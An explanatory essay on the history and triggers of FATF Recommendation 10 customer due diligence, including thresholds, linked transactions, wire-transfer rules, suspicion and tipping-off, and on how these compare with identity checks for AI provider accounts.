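# When Customer Checks Are Required: FATF Recommendation 10 Triggers and Their Counterparts for AI Accounts

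## Customer due diligence, its triggers and AI accounts

Customer due diligence (CDD) is the set of checks by which a bank finds out who its customer is, who owns or controls that customer, what the account is for, and whether the customer's later behaviour fits what the bank has learned. National laws require banks to carry out these checks. Most of these laws follow the Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Recommendation 10 covers CDD and includes a list of triggers, which are events that oblige a financial institution to carry out the checks. Opening an account is the most familiar trigger.

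Since about 2020, some AI providers (companies that give customers access to AI models they run) have begun to check their customers. They have no equivalent of Recommendation 10, so each has had to decide for itself when to require more than an email address. FATF has revised Recommendation 10's list of triggers over decades, which makes it a natural comparison for those decisions.

### The FATF and the status of its standards

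The Group of Seven set up the FATF at its Paris summit in 1989. FATF (2026) lists 38 countries and territories as members, including Russia, whose membership the FATF suspended in February 2023. Nine regional bodies, such as the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force, extend the same standards to non-member countries, and FATF (2025) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in the whole network.

The standards consist of the forty Recommendations, Interpretive Notes that fill in the detail, and a glossary of definitions. The FATF adopted the current standards in February 2012 and last amended them in June 2026. FATF (2012) says countries should put the Recommendations into effect "through measures adapted to their particular circumstances", because legal and financial systems differ too much for identical rules. The standards do not bind banks directly; a bank's duties come from national statutes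 and regulations, which national authorities enforce. In the United States, these are the Bank Secrecy Act and the rules issued under it by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. In the United Kingdom, they are the Money Laundering Regulations 2017.

This arrangement is slow. In June 2025 the FATF rewrote Recommendation 16, which governs the information that has to travel with a payment. ABA Banking Journal (2025) expected the change to affect a FinCEN rule later, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026) reports that countries should be ready by the end of 2030. Until a country amends its own law, its banks follow the old version. The 2026 text of the standards therefore sets out what countries have agreed to require, which may be some years ahead of what a given bank has to do.

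The FATF cannot fine a country that falls short, but it can grade the country publicly. After assessors visit, it publishes a "mutual evaluation" that scores the country's laws against each Recommendation and separately scores how well the system works in practice, under eleven headings. It published the latest evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026, after a visit in March. Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, an opinion piece that quotes the evaluation at length, reports that the country was compliant or largely compliant with 30 of the 40 Recommendations, did well on nine of the eleven practical headings and got the lowest grade on the other two. The FATF placed the country in enhanced follow-up, the more intensive of its two follow-up tracks, with three years to complete a list of actions. The Treasury had already announced that the FATF recognised the effectiveness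 of the American system, while Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, reported that the country was falling short.

One of the two low grades bears directly on customer checks because it concerns the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a customer. The United States got the same grade for this in 2016, and has since started a federal reporting scheme and then removed most of it. According to Pycraft, the scheme now covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, while its designers intended it to cover 32 million companies. State registries generally don't collect the information either. A firm that wants to know who owns an American company will therefore mostly have to ask the company, which is awkward for a bank and would be just as awkward for an AI provider with American business customers.

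The FATF keeps two public lists of countries with more serious failings. On 30 October 2026 it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the milder list and kept Iran, North Korea and Burma on the stricter one. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported that FinCEN passed these decisions on to American financial institutions and told them to consider the decisions when reviewing their own policies. FATF decisions usually reach a bank this way, through a national authority with power over the bank.

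### The four measures and the list of triggers

Recommendation 10 opens with a ban on anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names. It then requires four CDD measures.

1. The institution identifies the customer and verifies that identity, which means testing the claim against reliable, independent documents or data.
2. It identifies the beneficial owner and takes reasonable steps to verify that person's identity too.
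3. It establishes what the customer wants the business relationship for, a business relationship being a dealing that both sides expect to last, such as an account.
4. It keeps watch on the relationship, checking that transactions fit what it knows about the customer and, where necessary, where the money comes from.

In the 2026 text, a financial institution must carry out CDD when:

- it establishes a business relationship;
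- it carries out an occasional transaction, meaning a one-off transaction for someone with whom it has no business relationship, above the designated threshold of USD/EUR 15,000;
- it carries out an occasional transaction that is a payment or value transfer of a kind covered by the Interpretive Note to Recommendation 16;
- it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing;
- it doubts whether the identity data it already holds about a customer is true or adequate.

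The institution must also add together transactions that appear to be linked and apply the threshold to their total. Otherwise a customer could bring in EUR 40,000 as four payments of EUR 10,000 without triggering a check.

Once a check is triggered, an institution that cannot complete it, for example because the customer refuses, must not open the account or carry out the transaction. If it already has a relationship with the customer, it must end that relationship. In either case, it must also consider reporting the customer to the authorities.

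### When to check and how much to check

Modern anti-money-laundering rules rest on what the FATF calls the risk-based approach, under which institutions should put more effort into customers who pose more risk and less into those who pose little. Under footnote 43 of the Interpretive Note to Recommendation 10, risk helps to determine how extensive customer due diligence (CDD) has to be, but not when an institution must carry it out. A bank therefore may not skip the checks just because a customer is obviously harmless.

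Two imaginary customers come to the same bank to open accounts. One is a retired bus driver who lives nearby and wants a basic account with a capped balance to receive a pension. The other is a foreign holding company that expects large payments from several countries. Two other companies own it, and some of its shareholders are nominees (people who hold shares on behalf of somebody else).

Both meet the same trigger because both are establishing a business relationship, so the bank must apply all four measures to each. For the bus driver, this takes little work. The bank checks his passport and confirms that he is acting for himself. It can infer the purpose of the relationship from the type of account. Afterwards, it can rely on its ordinary alerts for monitoring and seldom ask him to update his information.

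The same four measures might take weeks for the holding company. The bank has to confirm that the company exists and who may act for it, then trace its ownership through both parent companies to individual people. It will want to know where the money comes from and why the payments come from these countries. A senior manager may have to approve the relationship, and the bank will watch the account more closely once it is open.

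A general impression of risk does not by itself trigger a check. Suppose a stranger with no account wants to exchange EUR 2,000 in cash and belongs to a group that the bank regards as higher-risk. The amount is far below the threshold, so Recommendation 10 does not require a check unless the bank actually suspects laundering or another trigger applies. The bus driver would have to go through a check if he wanted to exchange EUR 20,000 at a bank where he had no account.

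A fixed list of events determines when CDD is required, partly because a bank judges a customer's risk largely from what CDD reveals about who the customer is, who the owners are and what the money is for. If the bank used risk to decide whether to collect those facts, it would have to guess the risk first, and a launderer with a plausible manner and a clean-looking company would pass unexamined. Events are also much easier to audit. A supervisor can see from the records whether an account was open before the bank had checked its owner, but has little to inspect if the bank just felt that a customer seemed fine.

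The separation is not complete. The list itself reflects judgements about risk, such as the choice of EUR 15,000 as a threshold. A country may also exempt a type of institution or activity from some requirements, in strictly limited circumstances, where it has found the risk to be low, but an individual bank cannot make that choice. Suspicion also triggers CDD and rules out the simplified version.

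In February 2025 the FATF revised Recommendation 1 and several Interpretive Notes, including the one to Recommendation 10, to require countries to allow and encourage simplified measures where risk is lower. This can reduce how much checking a low-risk customer such as the bus driver faces, but he still has to show his passport.

AI providers have to decide how much to check (for example, whether to ask for a passport) and when to check (at signup, or only when somebody wants the strongest model). These two questions are easy to confuse. A provider could be very strict about the first and very loose about the second, with a demanding identity check that hardly any customer ever has to complete.

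### The parts of an AI account

The simplest AI account is a consumer's. To use a chatbot, a person typically gives an email address or phone number, or logs in through an account held elsewhere, and the provider sends a code to confirm that the person controls the address. This is weak CDD, because it establishes only that someone can read a certain inbox, and the name on the account may be invented. A paid subscription adds a payment card, usually from a bank that has done its own CDD, but the cardholder and the user may be different people. Some chatbots also answer questions without any login, which is about as close as AI comes to an occasional transaction.

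Businesses and programmers usually want to connect their own software to the model, so they open a developer account. The account is often in the name of an organisation, with an administrator who invites colleagues, arranges payment and divides the work into projects. The organisation may be a multinational or one person with a made-up company name. Unless the provider asks, it cannot easily tell which, and the beneficial owner is even harder to identify.

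The organisation then creates API keys. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. An API key is a secret code that the customer's software attaches to each request so that the provider can accept it and charge the right account. One organisation can have dozens of keys and cancel any of them without affecting the others. A key works for anyone who has it, so if an employee shares one with a friend or accidentally leaves it in public code, other people's requests look to the provider like ordinary requests from a paying customer. The closest equivalent in banking is a card and its PIN, which give access to an account but don't show who is using them.

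Usage limits cap an account's requests per minute, text per day or spending per month. They protect the provider against overload and unpaid bills, and providers commonly raise them automatically as the customer builds a payment record. A raised limit is one kind of access upgrade, a change that gives an existing customer a stronger model, fewer restrictions or higher limits. The customer may get an upgrade just by buying a larger subscription, or may have to apply and explain what the access is for. Banking has rough parallels, such as a larger credit line, but an ordinary current account does not become more capable after it is opened in the way an AI account can.

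Many people who use a provider's model are customers of a reseller, a business that passes the model on to its own customers. A reseller can be a large cloud company, a service that offers dozens of models through a single API key, or a small firm whose homework app sends every question to the provider's model. The provider has an account for the reseller but may know nothing about the reseller's customers. Banks have the same problem when they hold accounts for other banks.

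AI providers also use classifiers, automated systems that flag requests or patterns of use as possibly harmful. Depending on the provider's setup, a flag may block a single answer, send the account to a human reviewer or lead to suspension. Banks run similar software on transactions, but they have to infer a payment's purpose from its amount, date, location and parties. A classifier can process the words of a request, so it may detect evidence of what a user is trying to do even when the provider doesn't know who the user is.

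### Why Recommendation 10 does not apply to AI providers

The FATF standards do not cover AI providers as such. They apply to financial institutions and to a list of other businesses and professions that criminals have used to move or hide money, including casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals, lawyers and accountants. The FATF can extend this coverage, as it did in October 2018 when it added definitions for virtual assets, such as cryptocurrencies, and for the businesses that deal in them. In June 2019 it explained how the standards apply to those businesses. A cryptocurrency exchange holds and moves value for its customers, which is the kind of activity the standards were already about, whereas an AI provider sells the use of a model. If an AI provider also ran a payment service, the standards could cover that service but would still not cover the model.

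The FATF pays attention to AI. Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Concludes Fourth Plenary Under Mexican Presidency* (2025) mentions a horizon scan that warned of financial crime threats linked to AI and deepfakes, which are synthetic images, voices or videos of real people. The warning is about how criminals may use the technology, and it does not require the companies that supply AI to identify anybody.

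Recommendation 10 does not require an AI provider to know anything about its customers, though other law, such as sanctions law, may. The argument that a provider should verify identity before upgrading access, because a bank must do so before opening an account, is a proposal about good practice. A provider that rejects it does not breach any FATF standard.

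## 1977 to 1996: checks at account opening and for large one-off transactions

The two oldest triggers, opening an account and making a large one-off transaction, predate the FATF. Swiss banks accepted both in a private agreement first signed in 1977. International texts of the next two decades listed much the same triggers but set different thresholds for one-off transactions, or none.

### The Swiss agreement

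Since 1934 Swiss law has punished bank employees who disclose a customer's affairs. Foreign critics, above all in the United States, complained about this secrecy for decades. In 1977 the Swiss Bankers' Association and the Swiss National Bank, the country's central bank, drew up an agreement that required each signatory bank to find out who its customers were. The banks still kept this information from outsiders. According to a note published with the Swiss Bankers' Association's *Agreement on Guidelines for the Acceptance of Funds* (1977), about 85 per cent of the banks in Switzerland had signed by 1 July, when the agreement came into force. The remaining banks signed soon afterwards.

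*Swiss Bank Secrecy* (Dunant and Wassmer, 1988) describes the agreement as amended in 1982. A bank had to identify anyone who opened an account or rented a safe deposit box. It also had to ask for proof of identity for any transaction at the counter above SFr 500,000. A stranger could therefore make a cash transaction of SFr 400,000 at the counter without giving a name.

If the account holder was a company with no premises or staff, the bank also had to identify whoever controlled it. If that was another such company, the bank had to continue up the chain until it reached people or an operating business. Bankers found this awkward. Hirsch (1986), in *"Dirty Money" and Swiss Banking Regulations*, wrote that many clients would not understand why a Swiss bank was asking, since banks in other countries normally didn't, and might take the questions as mistrust. He also pointed out that the bank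 would find it very hard to check the name it was given if the real owner stayed hidden.

The agreement had a large gap. A lawyer or accountant could open an account for a client without naming the client, by signing a form certifying that he knew who the client was and knew of no abuse of bank secrecy. Hirsch reported that people were using this exception more and more. The Swiss banking supervisor objected and threatened to go to court, and a new agreement in 1987 narrowed the exception, mainly by excluding lawyers whose chief task was to manage the client's money.

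The same 1987 agreement cut the threshold for counter transactions from CHF 500,000 to CHF 100,000. The Swiss Bankers Association records a further cut in 2020, from CHF 25,000 to CHF 15,000 for cash transactions, after a critical FATF report on Switzerland.

The agreement was a private contract, but a committee could fine a bank up to SFr 10 million for breaking it. Each bank's audit firm also checked whether the bank was following the rules. According to Dunant and Wassmer, the National Bank announced in 1985 that it would withdraw because its job was monetary policy, not banking ethics. The bankers renewed the agreement without the National Bank, partly because the government might otherwise have written some of the obligations into law.

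### The international texts, 1988 to 1996

In December 1988, the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from large economies, published a short statement of principles called *Prevention of Criminal Use of the Banking System*. It calls on banks to make reasonable efforts to identify every customer who asks for their services, and to take particular care to identify who owns an account and who uses safe-custody facilities. Safe deposit boxes were an obvious concern because a criminal can store banknotes in one without any transaction appearing on an account. Under the statement, banks should also refuse "significant business transactions" to customers who will not show evidence of identity. The statement gives no figure for "significant" and is explicitly not a legal document, so each bank or country had to decide how large a transaction had to be to count.

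The FATF issued its first forty Recommendations in 1990. Its customer identification rule, then Recommendation 12, required institutions to identify their clients, "either occasional or usual", when establishing business relations or conducting transactions. It gave four examples: opening accounts or passbooks, entering into fiduciary transactions (in which the bank deals in its own name but for the customer's account), renting safe deposit boxes and carrying out large cash transactions. This list was close to the Swiss banks' list. It too set no amount for "large".

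The 15,000 threshold comes from the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 91/308/EEC* (1991), the first European law on money laundering. The directive required identification at the start of a business relationship, "particularly when opening an account or savings accounts", and when a bank offered safe custody. For other customers, it required identification for transactions of ECU 15,000 or more. The ECU was a unit of account based on a basket of European currencies, and the euro replaced it one for one in 1999. The FATF put USD/EUR 15,000 into its own standard in 2003. Because the threshold isn't indexed to inflation, it covers considerably smaller transactions in real terms than it did in 1991.

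The directive also dealt with some practical problems that a bare number creates:

- Several operations that seemed to be linked counted as one.
- If nobody knew the total at the start, the institution had to identify the customer as soon as it learned that the total had reached the threshold.
- If the institution suspected laundering, it had to identify the customer whatever the amount.
- Small insurance policies were exempt while the premiums stayed at or below ECU 1,000 a year, but if the premiums later rose above that, the insurer had to identify the policyholder.

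The insurance rule is an early example of a check that depends on how a customer relationship develops. An insurer could take on a customer without identification, keep them for years, and then have to identify them because the size of the policy changed.

The FATF revised its Recommendations in 1996, and the one on identification became number 10. The Commonwealth's *Establishing Know-Your-Customer Procedures*, a guidance chapter for financial institutions, quotes the revised text, which has the same four examples and still no amount. The main addition is that, where necessary, an institution should verify a company's legal existence and structure, and whether the person who claims to act for it has the authority to do so. Countries could still base the duty on self-regulatory agreements among financial institutions, as Switzerland did, whereas today's FATF text requires them to put the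 basic duty into law.

By then the practical rule was fairly settled. The Commonwealth chapter summarises it as requiring verification for every new relationship, for one-off or linked transactions above a "locally appropriate limit", and whenever laundering is suspected.

### What counts as a new business relationship

The first trigger in today's Recommendation 10 is the establishment of a business relationship. This covers passbooks and safe deposit boxes without listing them, as well as many arrangements that people wouldn't call accounts. The FATF lets countries define the term. European law requires an expectation, when the two sides first make contact, that their dealings will last. The Commonwealth chapter says the relationship begins when they reach an understanding that future transactions will take place.

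A traveller who changes money once at an airport has no business relationship with the exchange bureau. A shopkeeper who arranges to change her foreign-currency takings there every Friday probably does, even if she signs nothing, because both sides expect to deal again. If so, the bureau has to carry out CDD whatever the size of her first transaction, even if it is only EUR 200, while the traveller could change EUR 10,000 without triggering the occasional-transaction rule.

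The account-opening trigger also applies to the relationship rather than to each product, so a second account at the same bank doesn't normally require a new check. Under the Commonwealth guidance, a customer who closes one account and opens another does not have to prove her identity again if the bank has stayed in regular contact with her. The bank should still use the occasion to fill gaps in its records, particularly after a year without contact.

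### Why the check comes first

Recommendation 10 requires an institution to verify a customer's identity before or while establishing the relationship. One reason is that money moves quickly and is hard to recover, so confirming a customer's name is of limited use after the customer has emptied the account.

A less obvious reason applies when the money is still in the account. Suppose a launderer pays EUR 50,000 in cash into a new account and then fails to produce a passport. If the bank closes the account and sends him a cheque for the balance, he has swapped his cash for a payment from a respectable bank, which may be all he wanted. The Commonwealth chapter warns about this and tells institutions to return money only to the applicant. If they suspect laundering, they should consider reporting it to the authorities before they return anything.

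A bank can also refuse a new client much more easily than it can drop an existing one. Hirsch wrote in 1986 that Swiss banks should turn away doubtful new clients, but that a bank was in a far more difficult position if it discovered only later that it had been helping one. The Swiss agreement required the bank to break off the relationship at once, but Hirsch doubted that this was always enough.

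### When verification can follow later

Some ordinary business would be impossible if institutions always had to finish verifying a customer before the relationship began. For example, an investor may telephone a broker to sell shares while the price is falling, and the sale cannot wait for the paperwork. Recommendation 10 therefore lets countries allow institutions to finish verification after the relationship has begun, provided that they do so as soon as reasonably practicable, they manage the risk of laundering effectively, and the delay is essential to avoid interrupting normal business.

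The permission covers verification only. The institution must still ask who the customer is at the outset.

Paragraph 11 of the Interpretive Note lists securities trades and business not conducted face to face as examples where verification can come later. Under a separate rule for life insurance, an insurer records the beneficiary's name when the customer provides it, but can wait until the payout to verify the beneficiary's identity, since the beneficiary receives nothing before then.

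Paragraph 12 requires safeguards for the period before verification is complete. The institution needs procedures that set what an unverified customer can do, such as limits on the number, type or amount of transactions, and it should watch for large or complex transactions that are unusual for that kind of relationship. The paragraph leaves the actual limits to the institution. An online bank might open an account with a name, an address and a date of birth, accept deposits of up to EUR 500, and block all outgoing payments until it has checked the customer's passport. The EUR 500 cap keeps any loss small, and the block stops a launderer from moving even that sum onwards. The older Commonwealth guidance relied mostly on this kind of block. An institution could start processing the business immediately, provided it paid nothing to a third party until it had satisfactory evidence.

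Paragraph 21 also allows verification to be delayed, but on the basis of low risk, with no need for urgency. One of the simplified measures it lists for lower-risk situations is to verify identity only after the relationship has begun, for example if transactions on the account rise above a set amount. Paragraphs 11 and 12 require verification soon, even if the customer hardly uses the account, whereas under paragraph 21 it may never happen. A country might, for instance, let the provider of a mobile wallet used for bus fares and groceries wait to verify customers until their payments pass EUR 1,000. Most users would never pass that figure and would only ever have told the provider their names.

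This arrangement suits honest customers and providers that want as few people as possible to abandon signup. Its weakness is that someone who wants to move EUR 5,000 can open six wallets under six invented names. The limit on each wallet has little value unless the provider can tell that the six belong together. AI providers have since had the same problem with linked accounts.

### The 15,000 threshold and linked transactions

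An account holder can deposit EUR 20,000 without setting off the second trigger, because the bank has already identified her and should be monitoring the account.

For people without an account, the adding-up rule in paragraph 22 of the Interpretive Note turns on whether transactions appear to be linked. Suppose a man with no account at an exchange bureau brings in EUR 6,000 in cash on Monday to change into dollars, then does the same on Tuesday and on Wednesday. None of the three transactions is above the threshold. But he is the same person, and he has made the same exchange for the same amount on three consecutive days, so the bureau should add them together:

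6,000 + 6,000 + 6,000 = 18,000

The three exchanges total EUR 18,000, which is above the EUR 15,000 threshold and requires a check. The first two total only EUR 12,000, so the bureau must check the customer on Wednesday, before it hands over the third lot of dollars. If he had said on Monday that he would change EUR 18,000 in three parts, the bureau would have had to check him then.

Now suppose that three tourists who have never met each change EUR 6,000 at the bureau in the same week. The bureau takes in the same EUR 18,000, but nothing links the transactions, so it compares each one with the threshold separately and checks nobody.

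The transactions only have to "appear" linked, so the bureau doesn't have to prove a connection or show that the man was trying to avoid a check. He may have disliked carrying so much cash through the streets. His reasons could affect whether the bureau finds him suspicious, but it still adds the amounts together.

Other cases are less clear. Three people might come in separately and each send EUR 6,000 to the same person abroad, where only the common recipient suggests that the payments are linked. Or one man might change EUR 6,000 every two months. The FATF sets no period after which transactions stop being linked, so countries and institutions have to choose one. The thresholds also differ slightly. Three linked transactions of EUR 5,000 total exactly 15,000, which met the 1991 directive's test of "15,000 or more" but is not above the FATF's threshold.

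The adding-up rule also depends on information that the bureau does not have to collect below the threshold. If nobody has to give a name below 15,000, the bureau may not know that Monday's customer and Wednesday's customer are the same man. A clerk might recognise him, or the bureau might record names, card numbers or recipients for its own purposes. If he uses three branches, the bureau can connect the visits only through a shared record. If he uses three different companies, the visits will probably not be connected at all.

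### Keeping transactions below the threshold

People do try to stay below such amounts. The best-known example involves an American reporting rule rather than an identity check. Banks must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to FinCEN. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring* defines structuring as breaking up transactions to evade the reporting and recordkeeping rules, and gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on several different days. Because the deposits fall on different days, the bank does not have to add them together for the cash report, but it should report the pattern as suspicious if it meets the conditions for such a report. The FATF's threshold rule would instead have the institution add the amounts up.

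In one case FinCEN describes, a teller was filling in a cash report when the customer remarked that he had thought banks did this only above $10,000. The teller explained the rule, and the customer then kept his deposits below $10,000. The banks reported deposits of between $9,000 and $9,900 in $100 bills, and he deposited more than $540,000 in total. In court he claimed to know nothing about the reporting rules, but the jury convicted him of nearly 60 felonies. At $9,900 a time, that sum takes at least 55 deposits, so splitting creates a pattern that is easy to see if anyone looks for it.

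A single conviction cannot show how common this is. Nershi (2024), in *How Strong are AML Regulations in Practice*, looked for it in a new dataset of transactions from more than 60 cryptocurrency exchanges, after a new CDD rule had come in. The study uses bunching estimation, a statistical method that economists also use to find people who keep their income just under a tax threshold. The researcher plots how many transactions there are of each size. Without a threshold, the numbers should change fairly smoothly as the amounts rise. If the curve on either side implies 1,000 transactions in the band just below the threshold and the data contain 1,400, then the extra 400 are probably there because of the rule. (These two figures are only an illustration.)

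Nershi found significant differences between countries in the level of suspicious activity, and concluded that a country's laws are a poor guide to how hard it works to control laundering. The same threshold can evidently have quite different effects in two countries, depending on whether anyone enforces it. The method can show that more transactions than expected fall just below a threshold, but it cannot distinguish launderers from customers who value privacy or dislike forms, so the study describes the activity as consistent with laundering. Such an excess is still good evidence that customers know the threshold and respond to it.

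How much people split their deposits also depends on what else they can do with the money. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) examined ten years of suspicious activity reports to FinCEN. Reports of structuring below $10,000 rose by a statistically significant amount after the pandemic closed many cash-heavy businesses in spring 2020. The study attributes the rise to criminals who had been mixing their cash with the takings of such businesses and had to split deposits once the businesses shut. This is plausible, but the data count banks' reports, not customers' deposits, so some of the rise could have come from banks looking harder for structuring or from honest people with unusual amounts of cash.

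Banks keep the thresholds in their own alert systems secret to make this kind of avoidance harder, but a legal threshold has to be public because thousands of institutions apply it. Lowering it would catch more people, but the rest could still split their money into smaller amounts. The 1991 directive therefore combined its ECU 15,000 threshold with two rules that are harder to plan around. Institutions had to add up linked operations, and they had to identify the customer whenever there was suspicion, whatever the amount.

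## 2001 to 2012: wire transfers, suspicion and doubtful identity data

In June 2003 the FATF replaced its identification rule with a new Recommendation 5. The new rule kept account opening and large one-off transactions as triggers, and added certain wire transfers, suspicion, and doubt about identity data already on file. In 2012 the FATF renumbered its standards, and this list became part of Recommendation 10 with almost the same wording.

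Some of the work behind the 2003 list had started before the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the list was not only a reaction to them. An internal Basel Committee survey in 1999 showed that many countries' rules on customer checks were deficient and that some countries had none. According to the introduction to the Basel Committee's *Customer due diligence for banks* (2001), the committee published a draft for comment in January 2001, and by October the FATF was also reviewing its own forty Recommendations. When the Basel Committee (2001) announced new guidance on customer checks on 4 October 2001, its chairman, William McDonough, said that the attacks had underscored the importance of a rigorous approach. The attacks led to the rule on wire transfers and to much more attention to terrorist financing.

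### What the older texts already contained

The table compares the 2003 rules with the 1991 directive of the Council of the European Communities and with the version that Recommendation 5 replaced, *The Forty Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force on Money Laundering* (1996).

| Rule | 1991 directive | 1996 FATF text | 2003 FATF text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer on suspicion, whatever the amount | Yes | No, only report the suspicion | Yes |
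| Don't warn a customer about a report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Find out who is behind the customer | If there is doubt, or the customer is known to act for someone else | If there is doubt | In every case |
| Carry out CDD again if there is doubt about identity data on file | No | No | Yes |
| Identify people who send wire transfers below the general threshold | No | No | Yes |

European law therefore had the suspicion trigger twelve years before the FATF did. Under the 1996 FATF text, an institution that suspected money came from crime had to report it promptly. It also had to look into unusual transactions as far as possible and write down what it found. But no rule specifically required it to identify a customer because of a suspicion.

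Both older texts also had a narrower rule about doubt, which required an institution to find out who was behind a customer if it doubted that the customer was acting for himself. The FATF's example was a company that does no business in the country where it has its registered office. In 2003 the FATF made identifying the beneficial owner part of every check, whether or not the institution had doubts. The doubt trigger the FATF added that year concerns identity data the institution has already collected.

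### Why wire transfers needed their own trigger

A wire transfer is an electronic payment that one financial institution sends to another on a customer's behalf. In October 2001, the FATF adopted eight Special Recommendations on terrorist financing, and it added a ninth in 2004. Special Recommendation VII called for each transfer to carry the name, address and account number of the originator (the person who sends the money) through to the receiving institution.

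Before this, in a country that applied the EUR 15,000 threshold and had no stricter rule, a man with no account could wire EUR 14,000 abroad without showing identification. He could also have changed EUR 14,000 into dollars without a check, but the exchange bureau would at least have seen the whole transaction. In a wire transfer, the sending institution sees the sender, the receiving institution sees only the person who collects the money, and the banks in between see neither. If the sending institution doesn't identify the sender, the others have little chance of doing so. Police in the receiving country would have to ask for help from abroad, and would probably learn only that a stranger had paid in cash.

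The FATF wanted the originator's name largely so that police, prosecutors, financial intelligence units and the institution that pays the recipient could use it. FATF's *Revised Interpretative Note to Special Recommendation VII* states that the aim is to make basic information about the originator immediately available to them. A financial intelligence unit (FIU) is the national agency that receives and analyses reports of suspicious transactions, such as FinCEN in the United States.

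A threshold of 15,000 was also too high for terrorist financing. A drug wholesaler has so much cash to move that staying below the threshold would take many payments, but an attack can cost very little. Some of the transfers that the 11 September hijackers received from the United Arab Emirates in 2000 were below $15,000. The money may also be legal, such as somebody's wages. The Council of the European Union (2005) made this point in a new directive, which covered the use of "clean money" for terrorist purposes. A bank that asks where clean money came from may get an honest answer that doesn't help. The identities of the sender and the recipient are more useful, because investigators can compare them with other information.

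### How the FATF set the lower amount

The first official note on Special Recommendation VII (FATF, 2003) let countries set a threshold of up to USD 3,000, but only for one year, after which the FATF would review whether any threshold was acceptable. Even for transfers below the threshold, the sending institution had to keep accurate information about the originator and be able to produce it.

In 2005 the FATF settled on a permanent ceiling of USD/EUR 1,000. It wanted countries to be able to trace all transfers, but also told them to consider the risk of driving transactions underground. Someone who has no passport, or is nervous about showing one, may use an unlicensed money sender whose records the police will never see.

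The trigger in Recommendation 5 did not contain this amount. It covered occasional wire transfers "in the circumstances covered by" the note to Special Recommendation VII, so the FATF could change the trigger by changing the note. The list still works this way. The FATF used the same method in June 2025 when it extended the payment rule from wire transfers to other cross-border payments and value transfers, a change that ABA Banking Journal reported.

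Suppose a kitchen worker goes to a money transfer shop where she has no account and sends EUR 1,800 to her sister in another country. The amount is far below the general threshold, but the shop has to check her identity because the transfer is above EUR 1,000. The shop would not have to check her if she changed the same amount into dollars. Like the general threshold, this trigger does not affect somebody who sends the money from their own bank account.

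The 2003 note also exempted purchases with credit and debit cards, provided the card number accompanied the payment. Investigators can use the number to find the bank that issued the card, and that bank should know who the cardholder is. The exemption did not cover using a card to send money to another person.

### Who verifies what along the payment chain

Each institution in the chain can check only the people it deals with. The 2012 version of the rule, which became Recommendation 16, divides the work as follows for cross-border transfers above the threshold:

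- The ordering institution, which takes the instruction from the sender, collects the sender's name, account number and address, and verifies this information. It can replace the address with a national identity number, a customer number, or the date and place of birth. If the sender has no account, it gives the payment a unique reference number.
- An intermediary institution passes the information on with the payment. It does not verify the sender.
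- The beneficiary institution, which pays the recipient, looks for transfers that arrive with information missing and decides whether to carry them out, reject them or suspend them. It also verifies the recipient's identity if it has not done so before.

Special Recommendation VII had covered only the sender's details. In 2012 the FATF added the recipient's name and account number. It also began requiring names and account or reference numbers on transfers below the threshold, although institutions don't have to verify this information unless they suspect money laundering or terrorist financing.

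When the kitchen worker sends her sister EUR 1,800, the first shop looks at her passport and records her name, address and reference number, along with her sister's name. The banks in between forward all of this. The shop in the sister's town checks the sister's identity card and hands over the cash. It has no practical way to test whether the kitchen worker's passport was genuine, so it relies on the first shop. If the passport was a good forgery, every later institution receives a false name that looks as reliable as a real one.

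The FATF draft guidance on the current payment rule keeps this division of work. The payment chain starts with the institution that receives the sender's instruction and ends with the one that holds the recipient's account or pays out the cash.

### Suspicion overrides thresholds and exemptions

Paragraph 1 of today's Interpretive Note to Recommendation 10 dates from 2003. It applies both to account holders and to occasional customers, at the start of a relationship or at any later point. If an institution suspects that transactions relate to money laundering or terrorist financing, it should:

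- normally seek to identify the customer and the beneficial owner and verify their identities, regardless of any exemption or threshold; and
- send a suspicious transaction report to the FIU.

Suppose a man with no account wants to change EUR 2,000 at an exchange bureau. He takes the notes out of four envelopes with different names on them and phones somebody to ask how much to change. If the clerk suspects that he is laundering money for other people, the bureau must check his identity even though the amount is below the 15,000 threshold. Thresholds exist because most small transactions are harmless and checking all of them would cost too much. In this case, the clerk has a reason to think the transaction is not harmless, and a report to the FIU will be far more useful if it includes the man's name.

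Suspicion can also arise from a check made for another reason. The Commonwealth's *Establishing Customer Due Diligence Procedures*, a guidance chapter that reproduces the 2003 rules, says that an applicant who fails to provide satisfactory evidence of identity, without a good explanation, may give grounds for suspicion. For example, a bank that asks every new customer for a passport may end up reporting one who refuses to provide it.

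### When a check would alert the customer

Tipping-off means letting a customer learn that an institution has reported a suspicion about them or is about to. The 1991 directive banned this, and also banned telling third parties or revealing that an investigation was under way. The FATF had a similar rule in 1996. By 2003 it wanted countries to prohibit disclosure by law.

Staff can break this rule by accident. Paragraph 2 of the Interpretive Note warns that trying to carry out CDD may alert the customer, which could compromise the investigation. The man with the envelopes may have changed small sums at the same bureau many times without showing identification. If the clerk suddenly asks for his passport, he will probably guess why, and he could warn the people whose names are on the envelopes.

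The 1991 directive had created this conflict by requiring identification on suspicion while banning disclosure, and it had no rule for cases where identification would lead to disclosure. The FATF introduced such a rule in 2003. Under paragraph 3, institutions should take the risk of tipping off into account when they carry out CDD. If an institution reasonably believes that CDD will tip off the customer, it may skip the process and should file a report.

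In practice, an institution might work through the decision like this:

1. It decides whether it actually suspects laundering or terrorist financing. If the customer only belongs to a higher-risk group, the suspicion trigger does not apply.
2. If it does suspect the customer, it disregards thresholds and exemptions. It has to report, and normally has to carry out CDD.
3. It finds out what it can without contacting the customer. A bank may already hold a verified passport, and it can consult a public company register.
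4. If it still needs something from the customer, it considers how the request would look. A request that every customer gets at that point reveals very little.
5. If it doesn't reasonably believe that asking would tip the customer off, it asks for the documents, verifies them and files the report.
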